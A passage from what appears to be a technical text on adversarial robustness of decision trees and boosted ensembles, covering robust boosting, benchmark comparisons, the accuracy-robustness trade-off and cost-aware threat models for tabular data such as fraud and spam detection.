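For boosted stumps, the worst case is easy to find in L∞. Each stump tests only one feature, and an L∞ attacker can change every feature by up to ε no matter what happens to the others. We can therefore deal with the features one at a time:

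1. Collect all the stumps that test the same feature.
2. Sort their thresholds, and keep those within ε of the input's value.
3. Add up the stumps' scores in each interval between these thresholds, and take the worst total.
4. Add the worst totals of all the features.

This method is exact because stumps that test the same feature always receive the same changed value. In the three-tree example with thresholds at 0.4 and 0.6, adding up the worst leaves gave a bound of 1.5, but this method gives the true highest score of −0.5.

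Training adds one stump at a time, and each needs a feature, a threshold and two leaf values. For a fixed feature and threshold, the total worst-case loss is a convex function of the leaf values, so any minimum a search finds is the lowest possible. The algorithm adjusts one leaf value at a time until it reaches that minimum. It repeats this for every feature and for thresholds just over ε above and below each training example's value for that feature, then keeps the best stump. If several neighbouring thresholds do equally well, it picks the middle one.

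Each new stump is therefore the best addition to the current ensemble. The finished ensemble may still not be the best one, since the algorithm never changes earlier stumps.

#### Deeper trees

Finding the exact worst case is NP-hard for deeper trees, so Andriushchenko and Hein train against an upper limit on the loss instead. They assume that the attacker can reach the worst leaf of every tree at once. Write $g_i$ for the resulting value of $y_iF$ on training example $i$, added up over the trees built so far. When the algorithm adds a new tree $f$, the limit on the loss for that example is

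$$e^{-g_i} \cdot \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} e^{-y_i f(x_i + \delta)} .$$

The factor $e^{-g_i}$ is fixed while the new tree grows, so it acts as a weight on the example. Suppose the ensemble classifies two inputs correctly, both with $yF = 2$. An attack cannot lower this value for the first input but can lower it to −1 for the second. Their weights are $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$ and $e^{1} \approx 2.7$, so the second input counts about 20 times as much when the new tree is trained. Ordinary boosting would give them equal weights.

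The algorithm grows each tree one split at a time, choosing the leaf values as it does for stumps. An attacker can often send the same example down several branches, so a split that helps in one branch may not reduce the loss for the whole tree. Once the tree is grown, the algorithm works from the bottom up and removes splits that don't help overall. This pruning guarantees that every new tree lowers the upper bound on the worst-case loss for the training data, but not necessarily for new inputs.

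Andriushchenko and Hein compared this method with adversarial training and robust splitting, using boosted trees with up to four levels of tests. The budgets were between 0.025 and 0.3 in L∞, and these are the adversarial accuracies:

| Task | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Robust splitting | Robust boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 19.0% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 93.4% |
| Diabetes | 44.8% | 53.2% | 59.7% | 64.3% |
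| Cod-rna | 62.4% | 75.2% | 75.8% | 78.7% |
| Handwritten 1s and 5s | 9.3% | 91.0% | 97.1% | 98.7% |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 10.4% | 84.9% | 93.1% | 96.2% |
| Sandals and sneakers | 0.2% | 85.9% | 86.8% | 92.0% |
| Traffic signs: 100 km/h and roadworks | 94.0% | 91.6% | 90.3% | 95.3% |
| Traffic signs: 30 and 70 km/h | 68.6% | 73.3% | 71.2% | 79.1% |

Robust boosting came first on all eight tasks and lowered standard accuracy by at most 4.6 percentage points. On the roadworks signs, adversarial training and robust splitting both produced less robust models than ordinary training did.

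Adversarial training uses the changes that an attack finds, which may be less damaging than the worst possible ones, while robust boosting trains against changes at least as damaging as the worst. On the 2s and 6s, adversarial training also left many thresholds very close to 0 or 1, the usual pixel values, just as ordinary training did.

Training on an upper bound on the loss instead of the exact loss seems to reduce adversarial accuracy very little. Andriushchenko and Hein trained boosted stumps both ways. The exact loss gave higher adversarial accuracy on three tasks, the upper bound gave higher accuracy on four, and they tied on one. Training on the upper bound took about a quarter of the time.

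### How far does the smallest successful change grow?

Adversarial accuracy depends on the chosen budget, so it also helps to measure how training changes $r^*$. For boosted trees classifying all ten handwritten digits, robust splitting raised the average exact $r^*$ from 0.011 to 0.264 in L∞. On average, an attacker had to change pixels by about 26% of the brightness range to fool the robust model, compared with about 1% for the ordinary one. These averages come from only 50 images because the exact search is slow, but Zhang and colleagues found a similar increase. Chen and colleagues report 98% standard accuracy on this task for both kinds of model.

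The gains were smaller on most other data. The average $r^*$ rose from 0.014 to 0.091 on images of clothing, from 0.028 to 0.046 on forest cover data, and from 0.0028 to 0.0084 on simulated particle collisions. Each average was again taken across 50 inputs.

On smaller models, Chen and colleagues calculated the exact $r^*$ themselves:

| Dataset | ε used in training | Average $r^*$, ordinary | Average $r^*$, robust | Standard accuracy, ordinary | Standard accuracy, robust |
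|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 0.201 | 0.406 | 96.4% | 97.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.2 | 0.047 | 0.114 | 77.3% | 78.6% |
| Cod-rna | 0.2 | 0.034 | 0.054 | 96.5% | 88.0% |
| Ijcnn1 | 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 98.0% | 95.9% |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 0.3 | 0.064 | 0.315 | 99.8% | 99.7% |

A model trained with a budget of ε can still be fooled by changes smaller than ε. On cod-rna, Chen and colleagues trained against changes of up to 0.2, but an average change of 0.054 was enough to fool the trained model, which also lost 8.5 points of standard accuracy. The digits are an unusually favourable case because their pixels are mostly black or white, which leaves a wide gap where a threshold can be far from both values. Measurements spread evenly over their range have no such gap.

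Some of the robust models also needed deeper trees to match the accuracy of the ordinary models. On the 2s and 6s, for example, the robust trees had up to six levels of tests and the ordinary trees up to four.

Robust splitting also improved single trees. On the ionosphere data, a set of radar measurements, it raised a tree's average $r^*$ from 0.096 to 0.358 and its standard accuracy from 92.9% to 98.6%, or four fewer mistakes on a test set of 70 inputs. Chen and colleagues suggest that accuracy may improve because robust splitting prefers thresholds with few training examples nearby, and noise in the data is less likely to push examples across such thresholds. On the diabetes data, however, the robust tree was less accurate than the ordinary one, at 68.8% against 74.7%.

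### Eight methods on six datasets

Gerlach and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons of tree ensembles in 2025. They trained eight kinds of model on six datasets and repeated each experiment seven times. For every method, they tuned the settings to give both high standard accuracy and high adversarial accuracy. Even the ε used in training was one of these settings, and could differ from the ε used in the test. The eight kinds of model were

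- ordinary random forests
- ordinary boosted trees
- forests grown with GROOT
- forests grown with four-case robust splitting
- forests grown with Treant
- forests trained on data with random noise added
- XGBoost-style trees with four-case robust splitting
- ensembles trained with Andriushchenko and Hein's robust boosting.

The table gives the median standard accuracy, followed by the median adversarial accuracy, on three of the datasets:

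| Model | Fraud | Malware | Ionosphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 77%, 10% | 58%, 41% | 92%, 83% |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 76%, 3% | 56%, 45% | 85%, 80% |
| GROOT forest | 77%, 76% | 59%, 58% | 94%, 92% |
| Forest with robust splitting | 76%, 73% | 60%, 57% | 94%, 88% |
| Treant forest | – | – | 91%, 88% |
| Forest trained on noisy data | – | – | 92%, 88% |
| XGBoost-style trees with robust splitting | 74%, 41% | 59%, 46% | 91%, 80% |
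| Robust boosting | 78%, 78% | 60%, 60% | 92%, 90% |

On the fraud data, GROOT and robust boosting removed almost all of the accuracy loss caused by attacks without lowering standard accuracy. On the Adult census-income data, an ordinary forest already had an adversarial accuracy of 84%, compared with a standard accuracy of 85%, and the best robust models reached 85% on both. On the wine and German credit data, the best robust models gained only two points over the ordinary forest.

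Gerlach and colleagues point out that tuning an ordinary model for robustness can compete with robust training on such datasets. It is therefore worth measuring an ordinary forest's adversarial accuracy, and trying other settings, before switching to a different training algorithm.

Training with random noise was a poor substitute for a worst-case method. It helped on the ionosphere data, but on the German credit data the forest trained with noise had the highest standard accuracy (78%) and the lowest adversarial accuracy (50%). The ordinary forest had 73% standard accuracy and 70% adversarial accuracy.

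Small differences in these results don't mean much. The wine dataset has only 178 examples, about 36 of them in the test set, so a single mistake changes the accuracy by almost three points. On the ionosphere data, GROOT's two-point lead over robust boosting is a difference of one or two inputs.

#### How impressive are the fraud results?

The largest gains should be read with caution because the baseline was unusually fragile. The fraud budget of 0.00015 was meant to overturn 10% of an ordinary forest's correct answers, but the ordinary forest in the final comparison lost 87% of them. One with slightly different settings might have done much better, which would have reduced GROOT's advantage. The budget is also so small that a model can pass the test by placing its thresholds only slightly further from the ordinary inputs.

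Gerlach and colleagues also warn that a model can easily raise its adversarial accuracy by mostly predicting the majority class. They had hoped that tuning for both kinds of accuracy would prevent this. They suspect some of the ordinary boosted trees still did this on the fraud data, because the results varied widely between repetitions and some models seemed to have gained robustness by losing standard accuracy.

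Robust boosting may also have been predicting only the majority class, since its standard and adversarial accuracies were equal on both the fraud and the malware data. But it had the highest standard accuracy on the fraud data and tied for the highest on the malware data. If it was predicting only the majority class, no other method did better than that on unaltered inputs. Separate results for each class would show whether it was doing so.

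Gerlach and colleagues also write that robust splitting gave no improvement in their XGBoost-style trees, and that they don't know why. But their median results show higher adversarial accuracy than with ordinary boosted trees, 41% instead of 3% on the fraud data and one to four points more on four of the other datasets. The robust boosted trees were still well behind the robust forests on the fraud and malware data. The four-case shortcut they use may be part of the reason, but forests with a version of the same shortcut did much better, so the way boosting combines the trees probably matters too.

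#### Training time

Methods with similar accuracy differed greatly in training time. On the fraud data, with at most 10,000 examples, GROOT took 2.5 seconds and robust boosting took 47 minutes, while their adversarial accuracy differed by two points. On the wine data, GROOT took 0.4 seconds and Treant took nine minutes, and GROOT was more accurate both with and without an attack. Treant couldn't finish on the three larger datasets within the 48-hour limit, which covered tuning, training and verification.

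Gerlach and colleagues conclude that GROOT and forests with robust splitting are the most efficient choices. Robust boosting takes longer to train, which may be acceptable for a model that rarely needs retraining. But a fraud detector may need frequent retraining to catch new kinds of fraud, and tuning multiplies the training time.

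## Must a more robust classifier be less accurate?

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, robust training lowered the standard accuracy of boosted trees by 0.1 percentage points on handwritten 2s and 6s, but by 8.5 points on the cod-rna dataset. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable if an attacker can make inputs of one class look like ordinary inputs of another by changing them by no more than ε. If the classes are too far apart for that, there is a classifier that is both accurate and robust. But finding it may take much more data, and some types of model may have to be impractically large to represent it.

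### One reliable feature and many weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust, even with unlimited data. The two classes, +1 and −1, are equally common. The first feature equals the class for 95% of inputs and has the opposite sign for the other 5%. Every other feature is weak, with a normal distribution whose standard deviation is 1 and whose mean is slightly above zero for class +1 and equally far below zero for class −1.

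Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other. The sign of any one feature gives the right class only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero, and its sign is right 99.87% of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can lower all the weak features of a +1 input, which moves their mean from 0.03 to −0.03. They now look exactly like the weak features of an ordinary −1 input, and the sign of their average is right only 0.13% of the time. The attacker can't change the sign of the first feature, which would have to move by at least 1. A classifier that uses only the first feature is therefore right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

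Combining the two kinds of evidence doesn't help much. After the attack, a +1 input with a correct first feature has a first feature of +1 and weak features typical of class −1. An ordinary −1 input with an incorrect first feature looks the same, so a classifier that is right about one must be wrong about the other. Suppose its standard accuracy is 99%. Inputs with an incorrect first feature make up 5% of the total, so it can misclassify at most a fifth of them. It is then right about at most a fifth of the attacked inputs with a correct first feature, which make up 95% of the total. This limits its adversarial accuracy to 19%. (Making its errors on other inputs instead would gain it less.) In general, if the first feature is correct for a share $p$ of inputs,

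$$\text{adversarial accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1 - \text{standard accuracy}) .$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier with 96% standard accuracy can have an adversarial accuracy of at most 76%, while one with 95% standard accuracy can reach 95%. A classifier that gives up the last few points of standard accuracy can therefore be much more robust. But Tsipras and colleagues prove that, when the weak features are slightly stronger, a linear SVM trained in the usual way has a standard accuracy above 99% and an adversarial accuracy below 1%. Training against the worst case makes both accuracies equal to $p$.

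A shallow decision tree would avoid the problem even with ordinary training, which would put the first feature at the root because no other feature comes close to its 95% accuracy. If all the later tests compared weak features with zero, 62 of them in a row would have to contradict the first feature before they outweighed it. Boosted trees are more vulnerable because they can add up weak evidence from thousands of trees, much as a linear classifier does.

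### Patterns that predict well but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that real images contain many fragile but predictive patterns, and that ordinary training uses them because it rewards anything that predicts the class. Their patterns can be any function of the input, such as how furry an image looks. Write $h(x)$ for the strength of a pattern, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and $y$ for the class, coded as +1 or −1. They measure a pattern's usefulness without and with an attack as

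$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,h(x)\,] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y\,h(x+\delta)\Bigr] .$$

In the task with 10,000 weak features, the first feature scores 0.90 without an attack and 0.84 with one. The average of the weak features scores 0.95 without an attack but −0.95 with one. Ordinary training maximizes only the score without an attack, so it selects the average.

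To test whether real data has such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues changed small colour photographs slightly so that an ordinary network assigned each one to another class, then relabelled each photograph with that class. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", though a person would still see a dog. A new network trained on these pictures classified ordinary, correctly labelled test photographs well. The small changes must therefore have contained information about the classes that also applied to new images.

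In another experiment, they rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the patterns that a robust network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with good accuracy with and without an attack. When they rebuilt the images from an ordinary network's patterns instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

These experiments show that fragile patterns can be enough for good accuracy. But there is a trade-off between robustness and accuracy only if robust patterns can't replace the fragile ones. Robust patterns apparently can replace them on the handwritten 2s and 6s, where boosted trees with thresholds midway between black and white were almost as accurate as trees with thresholds just above black.

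Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples don't use predictive patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular trained model. Removing a blind spot doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

Comparisons between existing networks are also hard to interpret. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) attacked 18 networks trained on ImageNet photographs and found that smaller changes fooled the more accurate ones. Its fitted formula gives the L∞ change needed as about 0.046 for a network with 60% accuracy and 0.016 for one with 80%. But the networks also differed in design, so accuracy may not have been the cause. Kantchelian and colleagues found large differences in robustness among models that were almost equally accurate.

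### When the classes are far apart

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) argues that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness isn't inherent in image classification. The paper calls data $r$-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. On such data, a classifier that picks the class whose region is nearest to the input has perfect standard accuracy. It also has perfect adversarial accuracy against changes smaller than $r$, because a changed input is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other.

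This doesn't contradict the result of Tsipras and colleagues, because the classes in their task overlap. The first feature is sometimes wrong, and a weak feature can take any value in either class. What matters is which case real data resembles, so Yang and colleagues measured the L∞ distances between classes in four image datasets. They also trained networks on them. In the last two columns, the first figure is standard accuracy and the second is accuracy under attack, which is only an upper bound on adversarial accuracy:

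| Images | ε | Smallest distance between classes | Ordinary network | Robustly trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.737 | 99.5%, 86.0% | 99.6%, 98.7% |
| House numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 | 95.9%, 2.7% | 91.8%, 58.1% |
| Small colour photographs | 0.031 | 0.212 | 93.8%, 0.0% | 84.5%, 48.6% |
| Larger photographs | 0.005 | 0.180 | 93.5%, 7.9% | 90.8%, 82.3% |

The smallest distance is more than 2ε in every row. To get this result for the house numbers, Yang and colleagues had to leave out three of the 73,257 images, including two copies of the same picture with different labels. They also left out a few duplicates and very noisy images among the larger photographs.

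However, a large distance between examples from different classes in a dataset doesn't prove that the classes themselves are separated. If we drew 10,000 examples from the task with 10,000 weak features, every two from different classes would almost certainly be more than 4 apart in L∞, because at least one of so many random features nearly always differs by more than that. This is over 30 times the 0.12 needed to rule out a conflict at ε = 0.06, yet no classifier for this task can be both very accurate and robust.

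Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements don't prove that perfect accuracy and robustness are possible on all future images. They argue that close pairs must be rare, since the test images are also far from training images of other classes. The same would be true in the artificial task, so this argument isn't decisive. People can still recognise images after small changes, which is better evidence. But Tsipras and colleagues note that people are less accurate than the best models on some benchmarks, perhaps because those models use fragile patterns that people ignore.

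### Finding the classifier from limited data

The nearest-class rule requires knowing the whole region that each class occupies, but a training algorithm has only examples. A new photograph of a dog may be far from every training example and closer to a cat than to any dog.

The networks in the table had this kind of difficulty. On the small colour photographs, the robustly trained network correctly classified 91% of the training images under attack, but only 49% of the test images. It had learned to be robust mostly around images it had already seen. Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to reduce its dependence on particular examples. On house numbers, one robustly trained network with dropout reached 94.1% standard accuracy and 62.4% accuracy under attack, while an ordinary network with dropout reached 96.7% standard accuracy.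 Better training can therefore remove some of the loss. But on the colour photographs, a gap of about nine points in standard accuracy remained, and these experiments don't show whether better training would close it.

Robustness can require more data even when the classes are perfectly separated. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) studies tasks that a linear classifier could solve perfectly, even under attack. For a family of these tasks, the amount of data needed for good adversarial accuracy depends on the number of features, while the amount needed for good standard accuracy doesn't. A dataset can therefore be large enough for ordinary training but too small for robust training.

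Computing time can be another obstacle. Yang and colleagues cite an example in which a classifier that is both robust and accurate is much harder to compute than one that is only accurate.

With very little data, robust training can improve standard accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on increasingly large samples and saw this most clearly on handwritten digits. When the sample was small, training against small changes to the inputs discouraged the network from learning accidental details. As the sample grew, the benefit shrank, and eventually ordinary training gave higher standard accuracy. Many datasets in research on robust trees are small, which may explain some of the cases where robust training improved accuracy, such as the single tree on the ionosphere data.

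### Are the classes in tabular data far apart?

Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, measured separation on the kind of datasets people use with decision trees. On most of them, they had to remove less than 12% of the examples to make the rest $r$-separated with $r$ of at least 0.05. They call these datasets close to separated, but the result is much weaker than for images, where removing a handful of examples out of tens of thousands was enough. The distance is also small. Their yes-or-no features have the values −1 and 1, so if numerical features use the same range, 0.05 is 2.5% of it.

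The smallest number of examples we have to remove also limits the adversarial accuracy any classifier can reach. For two classes, it equals the number of non-overlapping conflicting pairs that Vos and Verwer use to calculate the highest possible adversarial accuracy. This limit is therefore above 88% for changes smaller than 0.05 on the datasets where removing less than 12% of the examples was enough. When no examples conflict, the calculation gives no limit, but the artificial task shows that there may still be one.

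The same reasoning helps to explain why robust training reduced accuracy much more on cod-rna than on the digits. For the digits, Chen and colleagues trained with a budget of 0.3, so two images conflict only if no pixel differs by more than 0.6. In Yang and colleagues' data, the closest images of different digits are 0.737 apart, which is too far to conflict. For cod-rna, the budget was 0.2, so two examples conflict if no feature differs by more than 0.4 of its range. Many pairs are probably that close when there are only a few features and their values are spread out. A much smaller budget might have reduced accuracy only slightly or not at all.

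A tree may be the wrong type of model even when the classes are well separated. Moshkovitz and colleagues prove that if the features run from −1 to 1, any $r$-separated dataset with $d$ features has a tree that makes no training errors, is robust at every training example and has at most $6d/r$ levels. With 20 features and $r = 0.05$, that limit is 2,400 levels. They also describe a problem in which every feature is −1 or 1 and the class depends on whether the number of −1s is odd or even. Examples from different classes are as far apart as they can be in L∞, but with 30 features, a tree needs a size of over 100 million to reach 60% accuracy.

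Smaller models are possible if a linear classifier can separate the classes with a margin. Moshkovitz and colleagues made their datasets linearly separable by removing, on average, less than another 7% of the examples. Their algorithm produces a risk score, which is a short list of conditions worth a few points each. For example, one model predicts whether a bank's customer will open an account after a marketing call. It starts from −7, adds points for conditions such as the customer being 75 or older (2 points) or the bank having called before (4 points), and predicts "yes" if the total is above zero. The algorithm adds a little noise to the training data to make the score robust. In their tests, these models were simpler and more robust than the alternatives, including trees trained with robust splitting, and had similar standard accuracy.

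Gerlach and colleagues write that robustly trained models are typically less accurate than ordinary ones, but in their comparison the best robust tree ensembles matched or exceeded the standard accuracy of ordinary ensembles on several datasets. Some of the perturbation budgets were tiny, and some models may have been predicting mostly the majority class. Still, ordinary tree training doesn't find the most accurate possible model, so a robust method can choose different thresholds without necessarily being less accurate.

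### Choosing among equally accurate trees

Many different trees can have nearly the same accuracy, so a developer may be able to choose a more robust one with little loss of accuracy. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, using sparse trees, which have few leaves. They used a program to find the Rashomon set, which contains every tree whose error, plus a penalty for each leaf, is within a small tolerance of the lowest possible total. On six tabular datasets, with tolerances between 0.01 and 0.04, the sets contained between about 100,000 and 1.5 million trees on average.

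They attacked the optimal tree using the exact method from Kantchelian and colleagues, with an L∞ budget of 0.1, and then tested the other trees on the same altered inputs. The more a tree's predictions on ordinary inputs differed from the optimal tree's, the more accurate it generally was on the altered ones. The rank correlation was above 0.7 (1 is a perfect match) on four of the six datasets.

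The attack was as strong as possible against the optimal tree but weak against the others, because it didn't search for changes that would fool them. The other trees' accuracy on the altered inputs is therefore only an upper bound on their adversarial accuracy. Some of the correlation is also to be expected, because when there are two classes and the attack fools the optimal tree, another tree can be right only by disagreeing with it. Hsu and colleagues measured disagreement on the unaltered inputs, so the result wasn't guaranteed, but it is better evidence that the trees have different weaknesses than that some trees have few weaknesses.

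When the trees were attacked separately, almost none was robust, and all but one lost at least 60 percentage points of accuracy. The experiments used three datasets and trees of up to four levels, and the attacker could flip one yes-or-no feature of each input. This is a harsh test, because many of these features record whether a number is above some threshold, and flipping one could require a large change in the original number. A tree that fails this test may still withstand small numerical changes.

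Hsu and colleagues suggest keeping many trees and switching to another after discovering an attack. In a small test with up to ten trees, changes that had to fool all the trees at once harmed each tree less as the number of trees grew. But publishing more trees also made the training data easier to reconstruct.

An earlier paper, *The Rashomon Set Has It All*, examines whether searching the set is enough to find a tree that is both robust and accurate. According to Hsu and colleagues, it found individual trees that did as well as those from methods that optimise robustness directly. A developer using sparse trees may therefore be able to get as much robustness as specialised training offers while losing only a point or so of accuracy. Under an attack as harsh as the one-feature flip, however, that may be very little robustness.

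## What counts as a small change in tabular data?

A slight increase in brightness means much the same thing at every pixel of a photograph. The columns of a loan application have different units and meanings, so it makes little sense to set a single limit on changes to all of them. Suppose a lender's model receives the invented record below. A researcher tests the model in the usual way, rescaling each column to run from 0 to 1 and letting the applicant change every column by up to ε = 0.05.

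| Column | Range in the data | This applicant | Largest change allowed | What she can really do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | $0 to $1,000,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | Exaggerate a little, if nobody checks |
| Amount requested | $1,000 to $41,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 | Ask for any amount |
| Age | 18 to 98 | 30 | 4 years | Nothing |
| Past defaults | 0 to 8 | 1 | 0.4 | Nothing, and 0.4 of a default doesn't exist |
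| Term | 36 or 60 months | 60 | 1.2 months | Choose the other term |
| Monthly payment | $0 to $2,000 | $222 | $100 | Change it only through the amount, term or interest rate |

The test allows her to more than double her income and become four years younger, but not to switch to the other term. An ordinary tree would split at 48 months, halfway between the two terms, so she would need ε = 0.5 to cross the threshold. With that ε, she could also add $500,000 to her income.

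The values in a record also have to be consistent with each other. At 12% interest, repaying $10,000 over 60 months costs $222 a month, and repaying it over 36 months costs $332. A test that raises the payment from $222 to $300 and changes nothing else produces a record that the lender could never receive.

Categories cause a different problem, because a distance needs numbers. Gerlach and colleagues numbered the categories in their datasets and acknowledged that this distorts the distances between them. For example, numbering loan purposes alphabetically (car, education, house, medical, wedding) and rescaling gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Switching from "car" to "wedding" then counts as four times as large a change as switching from "car" to "education". One-hot encoding, the usual alternative, gives each category its own yes-or-no column. This makes all switches equally large, but each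 has size 1 in L∞.

These choices can determine which attacks a test covers. For the IEEE-CIS fraud data, Gerlach and colleagues arrived at an L∞ budget of 0.00015. If the columns run from 0 to 1 and the tree's thresholds lie halfway between the category codes, as in an ordinary tree, an attacker with that budget can't change the category in any column with fewer than about 3,000 categories. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, used the same data but let the attacker change only categorical features: the type of card, the email domain and the type of device. A forest that does well in the first test may do very badly in the second.

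With images, ε is usually kept small so that nobody notices the change. Kireev and colleagues question how this applies to tabular data, using the example of a $200 payment from an Android phone. Raising the amount to $201 is a tiny change, but it is hard to say whether switching to an iPhone is large or small. Nobody compares the row with an original either, so a fraudster who can get a $2,000 payment past the detector has no reason to keep the change small.

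### Separate limits for each column

One remedy is to give each column its own limits, with separate limits for increases and decreases. GROOT accepts such limits, and Vos (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Decision Trees Against User-Specified Threat Models*, illustrates their use with a payment company whose tree uses the number of a customer's transactions that exceed $10,000. A fraudster can easily lower this number by making smaller payments. If the limits reflect this, the training algorithm can choose a column that is harder to manipulate.

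That column could be the customer's country of origin, and the tree might then falsely accuse people from some countries much more often than others. Vos therefore adds a separate fairness criterion to the training. This conflict between robustness and fairness is likely to be common, because the columns that an attacker can't alter include age and origin, which a fair model often shouldn't use.

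Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, turned expert knowledge about attackers into limits for training. (The first author is Yizheng Chen, not the Chen who introduced robust splitting.) An expert rates the cost of increasing and of decreasing each feature as negligible, low, medium or high. The rating takes into account

- the money the change would cost
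- whether the attack would still work
- whether the change would look suspicious
- whether the attacker starts from a malicious example or a harmless one.

Each rating corresponds to a share of the feature's largest value, and changes that are easier to make get a larger share. These shares set the limits $l_j$ and $h_j$, so the attacker can change feature $j$ to any value from $x_j - l_j$ to $x_j + h_j$. The limits can also depend on the example. For instance, the developer can assume that attackers change only malicious examples.

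Yizheng Chen and colleagues applied this to links that spammers post on Twitter. Such links usually pass through a chain of other addresses before they reach the harmful page. These are some of the ratings:

| Feature | Cost of decreasing it | Cost of increasing it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered by the chain, in km | High | Negligible |
| Number of countries in the chain | Medium | Negligible |
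| Number of domain names in the chain | Low | Negligible |
| Internet addresses per final page | Low | High |
| Tweets sent by the account | Negligible | Medium |

An L∞ limit treats all ten of these costs as equal, and training against the wrong limits can lower a model's accuracy both with and without an attack. In a small example with four points, robust training for L∞ chose a split with 75% standard accuracy that seemed to stay at 75% under attack. But the real attacker could increase one feature more easily than decrease it, and could barely change the other. Against this attacker, the split's accuracy was 50%. A split chosen with the right limits classified all four points correctly, with or without the attack.

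The training algorithm also replaces the four-case shortcut used in earlier robust splitting. It goes through the examples that could cross a threshold, one at a time, and puts each on whichever side makes the split worse. In the example with ten malicious connections just to the right of a threshold, it sends five to each side and finds the worst attack, which the shortcut missed. On four datasets, the new method found a more damaging arrangement than the shortcut in 88% to almost 100% of the splits it considered. Because it never reconsiders an example, it did worse than the shortcut in up to 9% of splits.

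To see how much the algorithm contributed, Yizheng Chen and colleagues first tested it with ordinary L∞ limits. The average $r^*$ of boosted trees was 2.78 times as large as with ordinary training and 1.25 times as large as with the four-case shortcut. For random forests, the ratios were 3.52 and 1.7. One of those forests was 92% accurate on data where 90% of test examples belonged to one class. Its average $r^*$ was almost four times that of the ordinary forest, probably in part because it rarely predicted the other class.

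For the Twitter models, they measured the smallest total cost of evasion instead of the smallest distance. Write $x'$ for the changed input, and $w_j^+$ and $w_j^-$ for the cost per unit of increasing and decreasing feature $j$. The exact MILP search then minimises

$$\sum_j \Bigl( w_j^{+}\max(x'_j - x_j,\,0) + w_j^{-}\max(x_j - x'_j,\,0) \Bigr) .$$

Of 19 robust models trained with different limits, the best was 10.6 times as costly to evade as an ordinary model. Training with these limits also gave higher standard accuracy, fewer false alarms and more robustness than training with a single L∞ limit. Larger limits usually reduced standard accuracy but didn't always make the model more robust, so the limits need tuning.

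The figure of 10.6 depends on the experts' ratings of relative cost, which determine both the limits in training and the weights in the test. If spammers can in fact shorten a chain's route cheaply, the true increase could be much smaller.

### What the attack costs and what it earns

Separate limits don't account for the total effort. An attacker who can change each of 25 features up to its limit can also change all 25 at once. Kireev and colleagues instead add up the cost of all the changes and compare it with a budget in dollars:

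$$c(x, x') = \sum_i c_i(x_i, x'_i) \le \varepsilon .$$

Here $c_i$ is the cost of changing column $i$ from one value to another. It can be any positive number, so it works for categorical columns too, and an increase can cost more than a decrease. The first work on spam filters already assigned a cost to each change. Kireev and colleagues say that researchers largely abandoned this idea in favour of distances after finding adversarial examples for images.

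A fixed budget ignores what the attacker stands to gain. Spending $30 to disguise a fraudulent payment makes sense if the payment is $2,000 but not if it is $20. If a successful attack earns $g(x)$ and the attacker wants a profit of at least $\tau$, the condition becomes

$$g(x) - c(x, x') \ge \tau .$$

Each record then has its own budget, $g(x) - \tau$. The company defending the model needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a model that is robust to an attacker with low costs is also robust to one with higher costs.

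Their attack uses the model's scores and doesn't need a gradient, so it works on trees:

1. List the permitted records that differ from the current one in a single column and stay within the budget. For columns of numbers, consider only values on a grid.
2. For each, divide the change in the model's score, in the attacker's favour, by the cost of the change.
3. Move to the record with the highest ratio, and repeat until the answer flips or the budget runs out.

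This greedy search usually found the cheapest disguise, but on average its disguises cost 1.8 times the minimum, and a few cost over 100 times as much. These are its success rates, averaged over a logistic regression, boosted trees and TabNet, a neural network designed for tables:

| Attacker's limit | Card fraud | Twitter bots |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller budget ($10 for fraud, $1,000 for bots) | 45% | 80% |
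| Larger budget ($30 for fraud, $10,000 for bots) | 57% | 85% |
| Must not lose money | 56% | 22% |
| None | 68% | 87% |

An attacker with unlimited money could disguise most of the bot accounts, but one who had to break even could disguise only about a fifth of them. The need to break even protected far fewer records in the fraud data. The average profit from a successful attack on that data ranged from about $10 to $125, depending on the model, and was highest for TabNet.

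Kireev and colleagues don't require a record's true class to stay the same when its features change. For card fraud this hardly matters, because a payment with a stolen card is fraud whichever phone sends it. But if a loan applicant actually pays off a debt, she may have become a better risk, and the model's new answer may be correct. The success rate of a cost-based attack can therefore include decisions that aren't mistakes.

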